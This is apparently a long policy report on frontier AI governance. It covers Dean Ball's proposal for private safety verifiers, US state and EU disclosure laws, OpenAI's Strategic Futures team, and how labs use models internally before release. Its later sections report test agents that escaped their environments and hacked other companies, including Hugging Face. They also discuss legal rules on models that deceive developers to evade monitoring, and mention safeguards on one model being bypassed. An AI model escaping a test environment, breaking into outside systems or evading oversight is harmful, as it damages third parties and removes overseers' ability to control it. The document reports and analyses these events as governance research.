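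Ball thinks the law should regulate AI companies rather than individual models. In *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, Ball (2025) pointed out that a legal threshold set at today's frontier will soon cover much smaller firms, because today's frontier models quickly become ordinary. Labs also update their models almost weekly. Many of the thresholds lawmakers had already written would have missed the first "reasoning" models, which gained much of their ability from extra training at the end of the process. Rules for the company could cover its research practices, its security and all its models, including those it uses only internally. Ball thought this would call for a "macroprudential" approach, a term from bank regulation for watching risks to the whole system as well as to single firms.

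One objection is that if labs are this powerful, they should not be making such decisions. Transformer's *Government control of AI has begun* took this view of models that matter for national security, though it also criticised the White House for improvising. Andreas Kirsch, who is campaigning for union recognition at Google DeepMind, has a related complaint about its internal governance. He says DeepMind relied on a strong safety culture and trusted leaders instead of formal rules, and that this failed when Google signed a Pentagon contract despite a protest letter from 600 employees.

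Ball thinks that outsiders should audit the labs, and that neither the government nor the labs can simply dominate the other. The government wants the labs' models for defence and intelligence work. If banks, universities and ordinary businesses also use frontier AI, they will resist any attempt by the state to seize it. Ball concedes that the government could use the Defense Production Act, an emergency law, to commandeer computing power, but he does not expect it to.

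The export controls of June 2026 are evidence against Ball's view, because a single letter took Anthropic's two newest models off the market. The government lifted the controls in under three weeks, which fits his idea that it needs the labs, but for now it has much more power over a lab than the lab has over it.

### How private verification would work

Ball's main proposal is for independent verification organisations, private bodies that check whether an AI developer meets stated safety standards. He set out a full design in a 2025 paper he wrote as a fellow at the nonprofit Fathom. One of his biggest inspirations was a paper on "regulatory markets" by Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark. As Ball disclosed, Clark is a co-founder of Anthropic, which such a scheme would cover.

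The scheme has five steps:

1. Congress or a state legislature creates a commission. In the federal version, it would include officials such as the director of OSTP, plus members whom Congress and the president appoint, ideally from outside government.
2. The commission licenses private verifiers. It would look at their technical competence and their independence from industry, and would not have broad powers to write rules of its own.
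3. Each verifier publishes standards for safety and security. A developer can choose a verifier, or stay out of the scheme altogether.
4. The verifier certifies developers that meet its standards and audits them once a year. A certified developer gets a "safe harbour", meaning that victims cannot sue it in tort (the law of civil injuries) for harm that other people cause by misusing its models.
5. A verifier can withdraw a developer's protection for breaking the standards, and the commission can take away the licence of a negligent verifier.

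A developer loses the safe harbour if it acts recklessly, deceitfully or with gross negligence. The safe harbour gives no protection under consumer or civil rights law, and it doesn't cover a lab's own use of its models, so outsiders could still sue if a model escaped from a lab's internal test environment and harmed them. Ball suggested that lawmakers could also limit the protection to smaller harms, for example those with less than $500 million of property damage. Above that line, courts might presume that a certified developer had taken reasonable care unless the victim proved otherwise.

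Ball is wary of having a government agency regulate frontier AI. He fears that industry would capture it, but he worries at least as much about other interest groups. Lawyers, doctors, teachers and media companies all have reasons to slow down a technology that competes with them, and a single regulator would give them one place to lobby. He also doubts that Congress would fund an agency properly. His example is the Commerce Department's export control bureau, which was short of money and ran on old computer systems even though both parties supported its work on AI chips.

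Ball considered two other substitutes and rejected both as the main way to govern frontier AI in the United States. The first was control through computer chips. Chips that reported how people were using them could catch some misuse, but he thought they would amount to a government-mandated security hole in every machine. The second was an international regulator. He saw no path to one while the United States and China were in conflict, and he thought private verifiers could work across borders more easily than governments can.

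When verifiers compete, a developer may choose the most lenient one. Ball's remedy is to penalise all of a verifier's clients when it fails. If labs A and B both pick a lax verifier, and B's poorly checked model then causes a disaster, the commission can revoke the verifier's licence, which ends legal protection for both labs. Each lab therefore has a reason to avoid a verifier with a bad reputation.

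Ball calls this a blunt instrument, and I doubt it is enough. It works only after something has gone badly wrong. There are also very few frontier labs, so if most of them used the same verifier, revoking its licence would expose most of the industry to lawsuits at once, and the commission might not dare to do it. Credit rating agencies had a similar conflict of interest before the 2008 financial crisis, when banks paid them to rate the banks' own securities and could shop around for a good rating.

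Staffing is another difficulty. In SmarterX's *The Government Says Its AI Testing Is Voluntary*, Paul Roetzer put the number of top-tier AI researchers in the United States at no more than about 500 and asked who would audit labs instead of working in them. Ball had seen part of this problem in 2025 and suggested making auditors sell their shares in AI companies, keeping people who had recently worked in the industry off verifiers' boards, and capping the proportion of staff with an industry background. These rules would make verifiers more independent but even harder to staff. He hopes AI tools will let small teams do much more auditing. An August 2026 article in Fortune argued that verification would become a field of its own once the law created a market for it.

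### From SB 1047 to disclosure laws

Ball began working on private governance in late 2024, after California's governor vetoed SB 1047, a bill on the safety of frontier models. He objected to the bill's reliance on negligence law. Under that law, if someone used a model to injure a third party, a judge or jury could decide afterwards whether the developer had been careful enough.

Ball argued that AI is a platform technology, like electricity or the telephone network. A phone company is not liable to the victim of a fraud committed over the phone, and he thought AI developers should have similar protection. Negligence depends on whether the developer could reasonably have foreseen the harm. Since people use intelligence for everything, he thought it would be hard to name a harm that a developer of human-level AI could not have foreseen. He compared such a developer to someone who finds a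 spring whose water gives apes human intelligence, sells the water, and is then liable for everything the apes ever do with that intelligence.

Ball also had practical objections. He argued that injured people tend to sue whoever has the most money. If Manus, a Chinese AI agent built partly on an Anthropic model, harmed someone, Anthropic would be the easiest company to sue, however little it was to blame. Developers of open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, would almost always lose in court, because a closed model can always have stronger safeguards. Only about half of the money that American courts award in tort cases reaches the victims, compared with about 85% in the federal scheme for vaccine injuries.

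The comparison with electricity is the weakest part of Ball's argument. An AI developer can often tell when a customer is planning a fraud and refuse to help, whereas a power company cannot tell what its customers use electricity for. Ball seems to accept this, because he included monitoring for illicit requests among the safeguards that only developers can take the lead on. He also imagined AI agents committing 10,000 frauds in a day, and said that going after only the users would leave developers with little reason to prevent them. So he agrees that developers should bear some responsibility, but he wants experts to define it in advance, whereas SB 1047 would have left much of it to juries. His approach would make the rules more predictable for labs, but a fraud victim might have nobody to sue except a fraudster the police cannot find.

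Ball is much more supportive of disclosure rules. California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 all contain transparency rules for frontier developers. He told The Cognitive Revolution that their wording was "remarkably similar", and he thought the states had deliberately avoided a patchwork of conflicting duties. He called the risks they address, such as cyberattacks and biological weapons, "clearly not fake anymore". Disclosure also fits his wider proposal because auditors can check a published safety plan.

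Ball could support SB 53 without accepting the kind of liability he disliked in SB 1047, so his position changed less than it appears. He has moved further on audits. In 2025 he wanted them to be voluntary, with legal protection for labs that opted in. By June 2026 he was counting Illinois's compulsory audits as a win, along with laws in Connecticut and Virginia that authorised studies or pilot programmes for verifiers. He said there had been more momentum than he would have guessed a year earlier.

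Ball supports a federal law that would preempt state AI laws, but he thinks many of its advocates are attacking the wrong state laws. They focus on frontier safety laws, which he considers well written. He is more concerned about the hundreds of state laws on deepfakes, and about rules on algorithmic pricing and mental health chatbots. Illinois, for instance, allows only humans to provide mental health services, and Ball worries that a chatbot could break that law just by responding to someone who says they are sad.

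The bill he praised in June doesn't solve this. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft of the Great American AI Act on 4 June. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) identified transparency, audits and preemption as its key provisions. According to AI Central's *Free to Build*, states would lose the power to regulate the development of AI models for three years, but could mostly still regulate how people use AI. That would displace the kind of state laws Ball likes and leave many he dislikes. He called the draft imperfect, and he could reasonably accept the trade-off if Congress replaced the states' safety rules with equally good ones.

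Ball's ideas probably influenced the draft, though it is hard to say how much. A writer from Fathom said in the Washington Examiner's *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate* that the bill built on a model developed at Fathom. In July, Obernolte and Trahan turned one part of the draft into a bill with compulsory audits and transparency reports for large developers, the Washington Examiner's *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House* reported. By December, Trahan had revised the proposal, now called the FRONTIER Act, but Congress had not passed it. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026) reported that the revised proposal would not override stronger state laws and would set no binding federal safety standards.

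### Secret testing and the essay of 26 June

Ball's sharpest criticism of the government in mid-2026 was of the classified, NSA-led testing scheme in the June executive order. He called the NSA's hacking experts "quite excellent", but feared a future in which officials test models the public doesn't know about, against standards nobody can disclose, and then decide in secret who may use them. He said a government monopoly on frontier AI could be very dangerous for civil liberties under any president.

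He also thinks secrecy leads to worse decisions. He compares a society to a computer with many processors, because millions of people separately work out how to deal with a new technology. When Congress debates a law in public, it can draw on what they have learned. Ball guessed that about 20 people were improvising the administration's policy and that 15 of them knew little about AI.

In *Leviathan Waking* (2026), Ball explained the export controls with a story about a country that has no drug regulator. A company there releases a drug that can save millions of lives without going through the government's voluntary safety review. After a few patients are hospitalised, the government bans the drug indefinitely without saying what would satisfy it. Within weeks the country has gone from hardly any regulation to far too much. The story is favourable to Anthropic, but Ball also portrays the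 company as obstinate and blames both sides for the loss of trust.

Ball's fullest set of recommendations came ten days later, in the Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026), a list of 35 thoughts, not all of them recommendations. In a passage that the programmer Simon Willison (2026) quoted, Ball argued that labs earn back much of the cost of a frontier model in the first few months after its release, before competitors catch up, so each week of delay is expensive. He added that nobody builds a $100 billion data centre to serve only the 100 or so companies that the government approves.

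The first half of the essay is about what had gone wrong. Ball argued that the voluntary scheme had become a compulsory licence in practice, and that not even the administration knew what a lab had to do to get one. Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger who writes as thezvi, in *The Once And Future Fable #5*, gave a detailed summary of the second half. Ball's main recommendations were:

- Build a federal system from the laws of California, New York and Illinois and from the safety plans that labs already publish.
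- Regulate the lab as a whole instead of each model.
- Have private auditors check each lab against its own plans, including how it governs recursive self-improvement, and have the government certify the auditors.
- Use both rewards and penalties to make labs comply, and expect best practice to emerge over several years.
- Let national security agencies run their own tests and help to defend against cyberattacks and biological threats.
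- Release frontier models widely, probably with overly cautious safeguards at first, and adjust them with experience.

Ball warned that the government's approach would "break the AI industry within three to six months". This prediction was never tested. The government lifted its controls on Anthropic's models four days after the essay, and OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to the public on 9 July, according to the Center for AI Safety's *New Model Releases From OpenAI, SpaceXAI, and Meta*. Mowshowitz had more accurately expected the White House to allow the models' release after some delay.

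Mowshowitz agreed with most of Ball's diagnosis but called the recommendations "the least you can do". He also thought some limits on access to the best models were necessary. If attackers and defenders get a powerful hacking model on the same day, the attackers can do a lot of damage before the defenders repair their software. Ball's answer is to release models with cautious safeguards. That helps only if the safeguards hold, and researchers had found a way around some of Fable 5's safeguards within days.

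A commentary from Brookings, a Washington think tank, welcomed compulsory audits but also called for serious criminal and civil penalties for companies that break the rules. A weakness in Ball's proposal is that a lab with a weak safety plan can easily pass if auditors check it only against that plan. In the 2025 version of his proposal, the verifiers wrote the standards, which gave them more control over quality.

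Ball has also said that political institutions should decide how safe is safe enough, and that technical bodies should determine whether a lab has met that level. Yet in the June version, the lab itself seems to decide much of what counts as safe enough, at least until best practice emerges or Congress sets a minimum.

The Supreme Court made this harder in the same week by ruling, in *Trump v. Slaughter*, that the president can fire the heads of most independent agencies at will. Ball agreed with the decision and said that private governance was one way to keep technical judgements out of politics. Mowshowitz thought the ruling was terrible because presidents could use regulators to punish their opponents. I think Ball's scheme faces the same danger. A president who could fire the members of the licensing commission could press them to revoke the licence of a verifier that had approved a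 lab the president opposed. Ball's narrow limits on the commission's powers would reduce this risk but not remove it.

Some critics of regulation want much less of it than Ball does. The lawyer Preston Byrne argues that using a language model is a form of expression, so Congress probably has no power to control how ordinary people use one. Ball has some sympathy with this argument and wants lawyers to find good test cases for treating the creation, distribution and use of frontier AI as protected speech. He accepts that winning such a case could rule out some useful regulation, such as detailed rules on how labs align their models, but he thinks rules for labs as companies would mostly survive. Mowshowitz replied that a government with no control over how people use a model would try to stop labs from training it.

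In *Radical Optionality*, Winter and Bullock (2026) take a position between these camps. They share Ball's fear of regulating too much too early but put more weight on building up the government's own abilities in the meantime. Ball's essay gives them some support. He complained that almost nobody making AI policy had worked at a frontier lab, and noted separately that CAISI had been under a stop-work order for most of the dispute over Fable 5. Even if private auditors do most of the work, someone in government has to be able to judge how good they are.

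### Planning for recursive self-improvement

In *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)* (February 2026), Ball predicted that the effective workforces of frontier labs would grow from thousands to hundreds of thousands within one or two years, and that most of the new workers would be AI agents trying to improve AI. OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* (September 2026) that it had met its goal of an "automated research intern" and was aiming for an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

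Ball leans towards expecting this to produce steady progress rather than a sudden jump, but he told The Cognitive Revolution that he would still "measure twice and cut once". Clark (2026), in *Automating AI Research*, sounds more alarmed. He gives a chance of at least 60% that an AI system will be able to build its own successor with no human involvement by the end of 2028, which would leave only about two years to prepare. The two views are compatible, because Clark is forecasting when people will no longer be needed, and progress could still be fairly smooth after that.

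Someone who expects gradual progress can still have good reason to plan for a jump. Suppose a jump has a 10% chance of happening, and planning in advance would prevent a fifth of the damage. The plan prevents 2% of the damage on average (10% of 20%), so it is worth making if the damage would be more than 50 times what the plan costs. If the chance is 20%, the threshold falls to 25 times. A few dozen experts writing procedures and running exercises would cost millions of dollars, while losing control of a very capable AI system could easily cost many billions. It would also be too late to start planning once the jump had begun.

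This reasoning creates problems for Ball's own proposals. A yearly audit could miss a sudden jump, so auditors would need continuous access, or at least labs would need a duty to call them in when progress passes an agreed point. Somebody would also need the authority to tell a lab to stop. The safe harbour in Ball's 2025 scheme gives labs no extra reason to be careful here, since it covers only misuse by customers. Ordinary liability would still apply to a lab's own use of its models, but it is a weak safeguard because a lawsuit would come only after a catastrophe.

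The same calculation can also justify measures far more drastic and burdensome than a plan. If the possible damage is large enough, even a 10% chance would support licensing or a compulsory slowdown. Ball can resist this only by arguing that such measures could themselves do lasting harm. He thinks they could, by locking in bad rules and concentrating AI in the hands of the government and a few large companies. So he and people who want stronger regulation could agree on the chance of a jump and still disagree about what to do, because they differ on how dangerous government control would be.

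Ball also mentioned a point from Rohin Shah, a safety researcher at Google DeepMind, that labs want serious plans but not rigid promises made under great uncertainty. This is sensible, though flexible plans are easier to abandon when a competitor is catching up. A lab that wants to slow down may need to know that its rivals will too.

### Safety agreements and antitrust law

American antitrust law makes this kind of agreement risky. If competing companies agree to release products more slowly, courts may treat them as a cartel. Ball raised a milder form of this problem in 2025, when he wrote that labs might be afraid even to share safety research directly with one another. He thought a neutral go-between could help, and noted that the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, was already partly filling that role.

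In June 2026 Ball was interested in a further step, a "no-action letter" in which the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) would say that it would not treat narrowly defined cooperation on a slowdown as cartel behaviour. The FTC enforces antitrust law alongside the Justice Department. Ball wanted the limits drawn carefully because companies can present anti-competitive conduct as safety. He gave the example of safeguards in Fable 5 that made some of the model's answers worse.

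Three months later, on 18 September, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, claiming that public support by the companies' leaders for slowing AI development amounted to an illegal agreement (Associated Press, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*, September 2026). Anthropic's Dario Amodei had asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver for safety talks, while Sam Altman had said safety work need not wait for one.

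An FTC letter would not have prevented this suit, because it would tell companies what the FTC intends to do, but customers and state attorneys general can bring their own antitrust cases. A court might consider the letter but would not have to follow it. Only Congress could give the labs firm protection, by passing an exemption.

In *AI & Antitrust* (November 2026), the US Chamber of Commerce, a business group, reported that most antitrust experts who answered its question opposed a formal antitrust exemption but would welcome guidance from regulators, which is close to what Ball suggested. Guidance could make it safer for labs to share test results or agree on how to report incidents, which regulators would probably tolerate anyway. An agreement to slow down is much harder to protect this way because it directly limits what customers can buy, and the labs' lawyers would probably still advise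 against signing one.

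## What is the Strategic Futures team for, and what has it done?

Ball wants Strategic Futures to work out what governments and OpenAI will need to do as AI becomes more capable, before either has to react in a hurry. In the team's first five months, the only public work clearly attributable to it was writing signed by Ball. OpenAI does not appear to have named any other member or credited the team with a bill or a change in company policy.

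### The mandate

Ball wrote in *Hyperdimensional* that the team's remit covers catastrophic risk, recursive self-improvement, jobs, and the labs' relations with governments and society, through both legislative proposals and governance inside OpenAI. He did not publish a list of projects, but his June interview with The Cognitive Revolution suggests what each kind of work might involve. A legislative proposal could close the gap left by rules that take effect only when a company releases a model. For example, the team might draft a clause requiring an outside audit once a lab lets a new model run its research experiments. The team would then have to decide how much research counts, how soon the auditors get access and what they may publish.

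One obvious job for the team within OpenAI is to plan for a sudden jump in AI progress. Ball wanted to choose specific warning signs in advance and decide how OpenAI would respond to them, including when it would go to the government. If OpenAI's agents began finishing in a week experiments that used to take its staff three months, and no warning signs had been agreed, the researchers most eager to carry on would be the ones deciding whether this was alarming. Ball also wanted plans for how labs might coordinate a slowdown, although he was sceptical of the idea. He said he had written plans for various scenarios while in government and had kept them out of the AI Action Plan.

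The two kinds of work help each other, because someone who has seen how a lab uses its models can write a more practical law. They also create a conflict of interest, because any rule on internal use that the team proposes to Congress would apply to OpenAI. The company would be recommending how closely outsiders should inspect some of its most valuable work.

### How the mandate changed after June

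When Ball launched the team's blog on 20 August, he described a more philosophical project. He wrote that the team's overarching question was how to restructure a free society so that people keep their rights and agency as transformative AI arrives. People in AI safety call the threat to those rights and agency "concentration of power," which Ball considers the largest and most serious category of long-run risk.

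Ball starts from the fact that governments have always needed many people to cooperate. Soldiers and police can refuse orders, and workers can resist taxes. If machines do the fighting and policing, AI runs the bureaucracy and most tax revenue comes from data centres, a government might be able to govern without the consent of most of its citizens. He thinks people could lose power this way even while elections continue as normal.

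Oil states are partial evidence for this. A government funded by oil depends less on taxpayers and often gives them less say. But it still needs soldiers and officials, so Ball's full scenario requires AI and robots to replace several groups of people at once.

Ball wants power balanced so that no company or small group can dominate, but not spread so widely that a single malicious person can easily harm thousands of others. He listed six principles to guide the team's work. One is that people should keep their autonomy in using AI, even if that means somewhat less security and economic growth. Another is that collective action against the most serious risks should be "as narrow and modest as possible".

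Ball admits that the principles conflict. For instance, he wants an AI system's high-stakes actions to be traceable to a responsible person or organisation, but he also wants people to be free to use AI anonymously in many settings. Records that identify the owner of a destructive agent could also identify an anonymous critic of the government. He says any tracing system must have privacy at its core, but he has not yet explained how it would work.

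Ball's August post omits much of the June remit, including governance inside OpenAI, and does not mention recursive self-improvement by name. The team's time horizon also seems to have grown. In June, Ball talked about looking six to 12 months ahead, but *Program Manager, Strategic Futures*, an undated OpenAI job advertisement, describes the team as an "internal think tank" concerned with how AI could change policy, institutions and society over the long term. The advertisement's description of the team does not mention internal governance either.

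What OpenAI has published about the team since July makes it look like a research and writing group, but the team may still be doing internal work. Ball was introducing a public blog, the advertisement was for someone to keep the team organised, and work on OpenAI's own rules would mostly be confidential anyway.

### Its place in the company

In June, Ball expected to report to Kwon. He also expected to look further ahead than Global Affairs, Lehane's lobbying department, which has to respond to the legislation OpenAI already faces. To show how fast the agenda changes, he said that a year earlier people had barely been discussing children's safety or data centres' use of electricity and water. He wanted his team to spot the next issues early enough for OpenAI to have a position on them.

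Lehane's Global Affairs department also has the staff to get a proposal passed. In September it added three people to work on state policy, according to *OpenAI expands policy team amid legislative headwinds* (Curi, 2026). Jessica Schumer, a former Obama administration official and the daughter of the Senate's Democratic leader, took the Northeast. Caulder Harvill-Childs, who had worked for the Republican speaker of Georgia's House and then for Meta, took the Southeast, and Thomas MacLellan took state policy on cyber defence. Curi also reported that OpenAI had influenced the AI transparency laws in California and New York. If Strategic Futures writes a bill, it will probably need Global Affairs to find sponsors and votes.

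It is a little unclear how separate the two teams are now. OpenAI listed the program manager's job under Global Affairs. That could mean Ball's team has moved under Lehane, or only that OpenAI's careers page had no better category for a policy job. This matters because a team that answers to the company's chief lobbyist would find it harder to recommend rules that cost OpenAI money.

Among OpenAI's technical teams, Preparedness does the work closest to that of Strategic Futures. It measures and predicts the dangerous capabilities of OpenAI's models and works on safeguards. It also covers recursive self-improvement, for which OpenAI advertised a specialist role, *Researcher, Recursive Self-Improvement Safety*. A sensible division would be for Preparedness to measure how much a model speeds up AI research, and for Ball's team to work out what the company or the government should do in response.

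Ball also named the legal team, the National Security policy team and the executives as partners. He expected to spend a very large part of his time with technical staff. He wanted people from many disciplines and did not require applicants to know machine learning or AI policy.

### Advice and decisions

Most of the work Ball has described is advisory. He wrote that the team would be "shaping" frontier AI policy, and told The Cognitive Revolution that he would help OpenAI set its strategy.

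The exception is his seat on an internal body called the MAC. Ball thought the name stood for Mission Advisory Council or Committee, but wasn't sure which. Its members include researchers, Global Affairs staff and people from elsewhere in the company. He said they make decisions together on policy and some matters of internal governance. He added that OpenAI had probably not announced this part of his role.

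Ball said all this before he started work, so he was not describing the MAC from experience. He expected to have one seat on a body that makes some decisions, but he did not explain whether its members vote, which governance decisions reach it or whether Sam Altman can overrule it. Neither he nor OpenAI has claimed that Strategic Futures can delay a release or stop the company from using a model internally.

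### Earlier teams with a long-term remit

OpenAI has set up teams to think about the long term before, and it closed three of them between 2024 and early 2026.

OpenAI formed the Superalignment team in 2023 to study long-term existential threats from AI. Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, and Jan Leike led the team. In May 2024, Leike left within hours after Sutskever announced his own departure (Hetzner, 2024, *OpenAI’s leadership shakeup continues*). OpenAI then disbanded the team. Leike complained publicly that safety had taken second place to new products.

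AGI Readiness advised OpenAI on whether the company and the world were prepared for artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most work as well as people can. Its head, Miles Brundage, announced in October 2024 that he was leaving and that OpenAI was splitting up the team. He wrote that he wanted to be more independent and that it had become hard to publish on all the subjects he cared about. Ball's condition that nobody at OpenAI approve his newsletter addresses the publishing problem, at least for him.

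The third team, Mission Alignment, was probably the closest to Strategic Futures. Altman announced it on 25 September 2024 and put the safety researcher Joshua Achiam in charge. Its purpose was to promote OpenAI's stated mission of ensuring that AGI benefits all of humanity. In early 2026 the company closed it and moved its seven employees to other teams, according to Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team*. OpenAI told reporters that this was a routine reorganisation and that the staff would do similar work elsewhere, according to Data Phoenix.

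A team's work can continue after the team closes, and OpenAI still has Preparedness, but outsiders can less easily tell whether the work continues once no team is responsible for it. Superalignment and Mission Alignment each lasted less than a year and a half. Superalignment and AGI Readiness broke up as their leaders left, which is a bad sign for Strategic Futures because OpenAI designed it partly around Ball. The team could also close even if Ball stays, as Mission Alignment did while Achiam was still at the company.

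### Joshua Achiam's departure

After Mission Alignment closed, Achiam became OpenAI's chief futurist, a job that involved studying the potential risks and benefits of AI. On 8 July 2026, two days after Ball's start date, Achiam announced that he would leave on 24 July, after nine years at the company.

Achiam said he had no particular reason for leaving, according to *任期不足半年，OpenAI首席未来学家宣布将离职* (秦, 2026), a report from the Chinese outlet The Paper. He had been thinking about it for a long time, and the moment felt right. He also thought he could now work for the same mission outside a frontier lab, because the rest of the world had begun to see what the labs had seen. Ball had just reached nearly the opposite conclusion about his own career.

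The two men's jobs overlapped. AInauten's *OpenAI's Chief Futurist Is Leaving the Company* (2026), drawing on WIRED, describes Achiam's role as sitting between AI safety and policy. He had also worked with Lehane on government regulation. OpenAI had not named a successor when Achiam announced his departure.

*OpenAI权力洗牌* (徐, 2026), an article in the Chinese technology outlet Leiphone, connects his exit with Ball's arrival. It cites unnamed industry observers who thought OpenAI was sidelining its safety idealists and bringing a political operator into the centre of power. The article offers no evidence from inside the company beyond the timing. It also says Ball's team is responsible for lobbying strategy, which Ball had described as the work of Global Affairs.

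The timing is weak evidence for a direct link. OpenAI closed Achiam's team in February, four months before it announced Ball's appointment. Achiam probably knew about Strategic Futures when he decided to leave, since the news had been public for almost three weeks, but the reasons 秦 reported did not include Ball. Strategic Futures has more plausibly taken over some of Achiam's former work, though OpenAI has not described it as a replacement.

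### The record to December 2026

Ball promised papers, videos, podcasts and blog posts. By 10 November, *Intelligence Age*, the OpenAI blog he had launched in August, listed no papers, videos or podcasts and three posts: his introduction, followed by *The eternal complement* on 1 October and *The future of the firm* on 28 October. On 18 November he added an essay based on his Harvard lecture. The Harvard Crimson reported that he had complained in the lecture that the industry lacked "a positive vision for our institutional future".

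The post on firms comes close to the team's agenda. Ball had written in August that AI would change how companies are organised, and that the team needed better ideas about how. In *The future of the firm*, Asirvatham and Mokski consider whether AI will work beneath human employees, beside them or between them. They also ask how this might affect red tape, workers' agency, the size of firms and pay gaps.

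But they have their own teams at OpenAI. They presented the essay as the second in their own series, and their introductory note did not mention Strategic Futures. They also called the blog a platform for "independent voices", whereas Ball had introduced it as his team's. So a post there is not good evidence of what Strategic Futures is doing.

The advertisement for a program manager suggests that OpenAI meant to build a team around Ball. The job doubles as his chief of staff, pays $250,000 to $280,000 plus equity, and calls for at least five years' experience. The duties include planning publications, keeping a log of decisions and coordinating internal review of the team's public work. The team's papers may therefore go through company checks that Ball's personal newsletter does not.

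It is much harder to connect the team with OpenAI's policy positions. The company's plan for regulating frontier AI predates Ball's arrival, and so does the broader policy agenda that OpenAI (2026) published on 3 June under the Global Affairs label. When OpenAI asked Congress for mandatory national safety rules in September, it largely repeated its position from June.

The document most likely to show Ball's influence is OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, a proposal for shared safety standards dated 30 November. Altman, his co-founder Greg Brockman and the company signed it. They wrote about preserving individual agency and preventing a concentration of power, much as Ball had in August.

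There are two reasons for doubt. OpenAI had already put "Democratization" first among its policy principles in June, so it did not need Ball to raise the subject. Altman and Brockman also wanted limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people, which seems a much bigger step than the narrow collective action Ball preferred. Ball may have helped with the proposal, argued against parts of it or had nothing to do with it.

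The team may also have done useful work that outsiders can't see, such as a memo that changed an executive's mind. It is still early to judge its forecasts. If the team began looking six to 12 months ahead when Ball arrived in July 2026, its first predictions can be checked between January and July 2027.

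## Who controls how a lab uses its models before release?

Labs mostly control this themselves. California requires large AI developers to publish how they manage the risks of internal use and to send the state regular summaries, but no American law on frontier AI requires a lab to get permission before using a new model internally. At OpenAI, the chief executive makes the final decision, which the board can overrule. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company, and California is now suing OpenAI over the break-in.

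### What models do inside a lab

A model that only staff can use often has more power than the version customers later get, because it can work on the company's own code and on the machines that train the next model. While bad code from a customer's chatbot is a problem for that customer, bad code from an internal agent could spoil the next model's training or break the software meant to catch such mistakes.

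Ball pointed out to The Cognitive Revolution that Anthropic had early versions of Mythos in January 2026, about three months before it announced the model. He seemed to expect labs to keep more of their best models in-house because of regulatory risk, security worries and shortages of computing power.

*OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (Kahn, 2026) reported that by early September 2026, OpenAI's agents were producing more than three days of research output for each day of human work. Even agents that often fail can add a lot, because a researcher can run several at once and discard the failures. In September, OpenAI said it had achieved an "automated research intern", a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction. Some of those tasks would take a skilled researcher several days, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone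 on the road to self-improving AI*.

The more research a lab's agents do, the harder it is for the lab to switch them off. A lab that delays a public release loses sales but can continue its research. A lab that stops using a model internally loses part of its research capacity while its competitors keep theirs. So the pressure to keep using a model is probably greatest inside the lab, where outsiders can see least. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, seems to share some of this worry. In September he called on AI companies to slow down voluntarily and asked for mandatory safety rules, Kahn reported.

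### Do the legal rules start only at release?

Ball argued in June that all the regulation governments were thinking about was "triggered by public release", while many of the important decisions would concern internal deployment. That was an overstatement, because California already had a law that covers internal use, but he was right that labs' legal duties are much weaker before release.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to anyone who trains a model with more than 10^26 computing operations, whether or not they release it. Most of its duties fall on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. These developers must publish and follow a safety framework. It must explain how they manage catastrophic risks from internal use, including a model evading their oversight, and how they review their safeguards before deciding to use a model "extensively internally".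 Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule, they must send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risks from internal use. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation.

That is more than Ball's remark suggests, but the company writes its own framework rather than following a standard set by the state, and the summaries are exempt from California's public records law. The only important duty that fits Ball's description exactly is the requirement to publish a report on a new model, with its intended uses and a summary of its risk assessments, when the company makes the model available to outsiders.

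The rules on reporting incidents have a bigger gap. A developer must normally report a "critical safety incident" within 15 days, but a loss of control counts only if it causes death or bodily injury. A model deceiving its developer to escape monitoring also counts, but only if this happens outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour and shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. The law defines a catastrophe as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. A lab whose agents broke into another company and hurt nobody could plausibly argue that it didn't have to report the break-in.

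New York's RAISE Act closely follows California's law because Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 on the understanding that lawmakers would rewrite it that way. Developers will have 72 hours to report a safety incident, and a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services will oversee the law. It does not take effect until 1 January 2027.

The EU's AI Act fits Ball's claim better. A company that offers one of the most capable general-purpose models in Europe must assess and reduce the model's "systemic" risks, including those that arise during development, and report serious incidents. But the Act exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market. Its preamble also excludes models that a company uses only for internal processes that are not essential to a product or service for others and don't affect people's rights. One duty can apply before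 release, since a developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will cross the Act's computing threshold.

The EU's code of practice, a voluntary guide to complying with the Act that OpenAI has signed, fills part of this gap. Signatories promise to assess risks throughout a model's life, with lighter tests at chosen points during development, and to tell the EU's AI Office how they have used the model to develop, oversee or evaluate other models. But they only have to submit the full report on a model when they put it on the market, so a lab could avoid submitting one for a model it never intends to sell.

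The Commission may soon test the limits of the research exemption. It plans to formally investigate OpenAI and Anthropic over agents that got out of test environments and hacked other systems, Reuters (December 2026) reported, citing Bloomberg. In October, The Next Web noted that some lawyers thought the exemption meant the Act did not cover such testing.

The Trump administration's voluntary testing scheme begins when a lab plans to release a model. The export controls the administration imposed on Anthropic in June went further, because they also covered the company's own foreign staff. For 18 days, the federal government controlled who could use two models inside the lab, relying on an emergency letter and no published standard.

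### OpenAI's own rules

OpenAI's main safety procedure is its Preparedness Framework. The April 2025 version covers three kinds of dangerous capability that the company tracks: biological and chemical weapons, hacking, and AI self-improvement. Each has two thresholds, "High" and "Critical". A model reaches High on self-improvement if it helps OpenAI's researchers as much as giving each of them a very good mid-career engineer as an assistant would have in 2024. It reaches Critical if it can fully automate AI research. One sign would be that, for several months, models improve by a generation in a fifth of the time that took in 2024.

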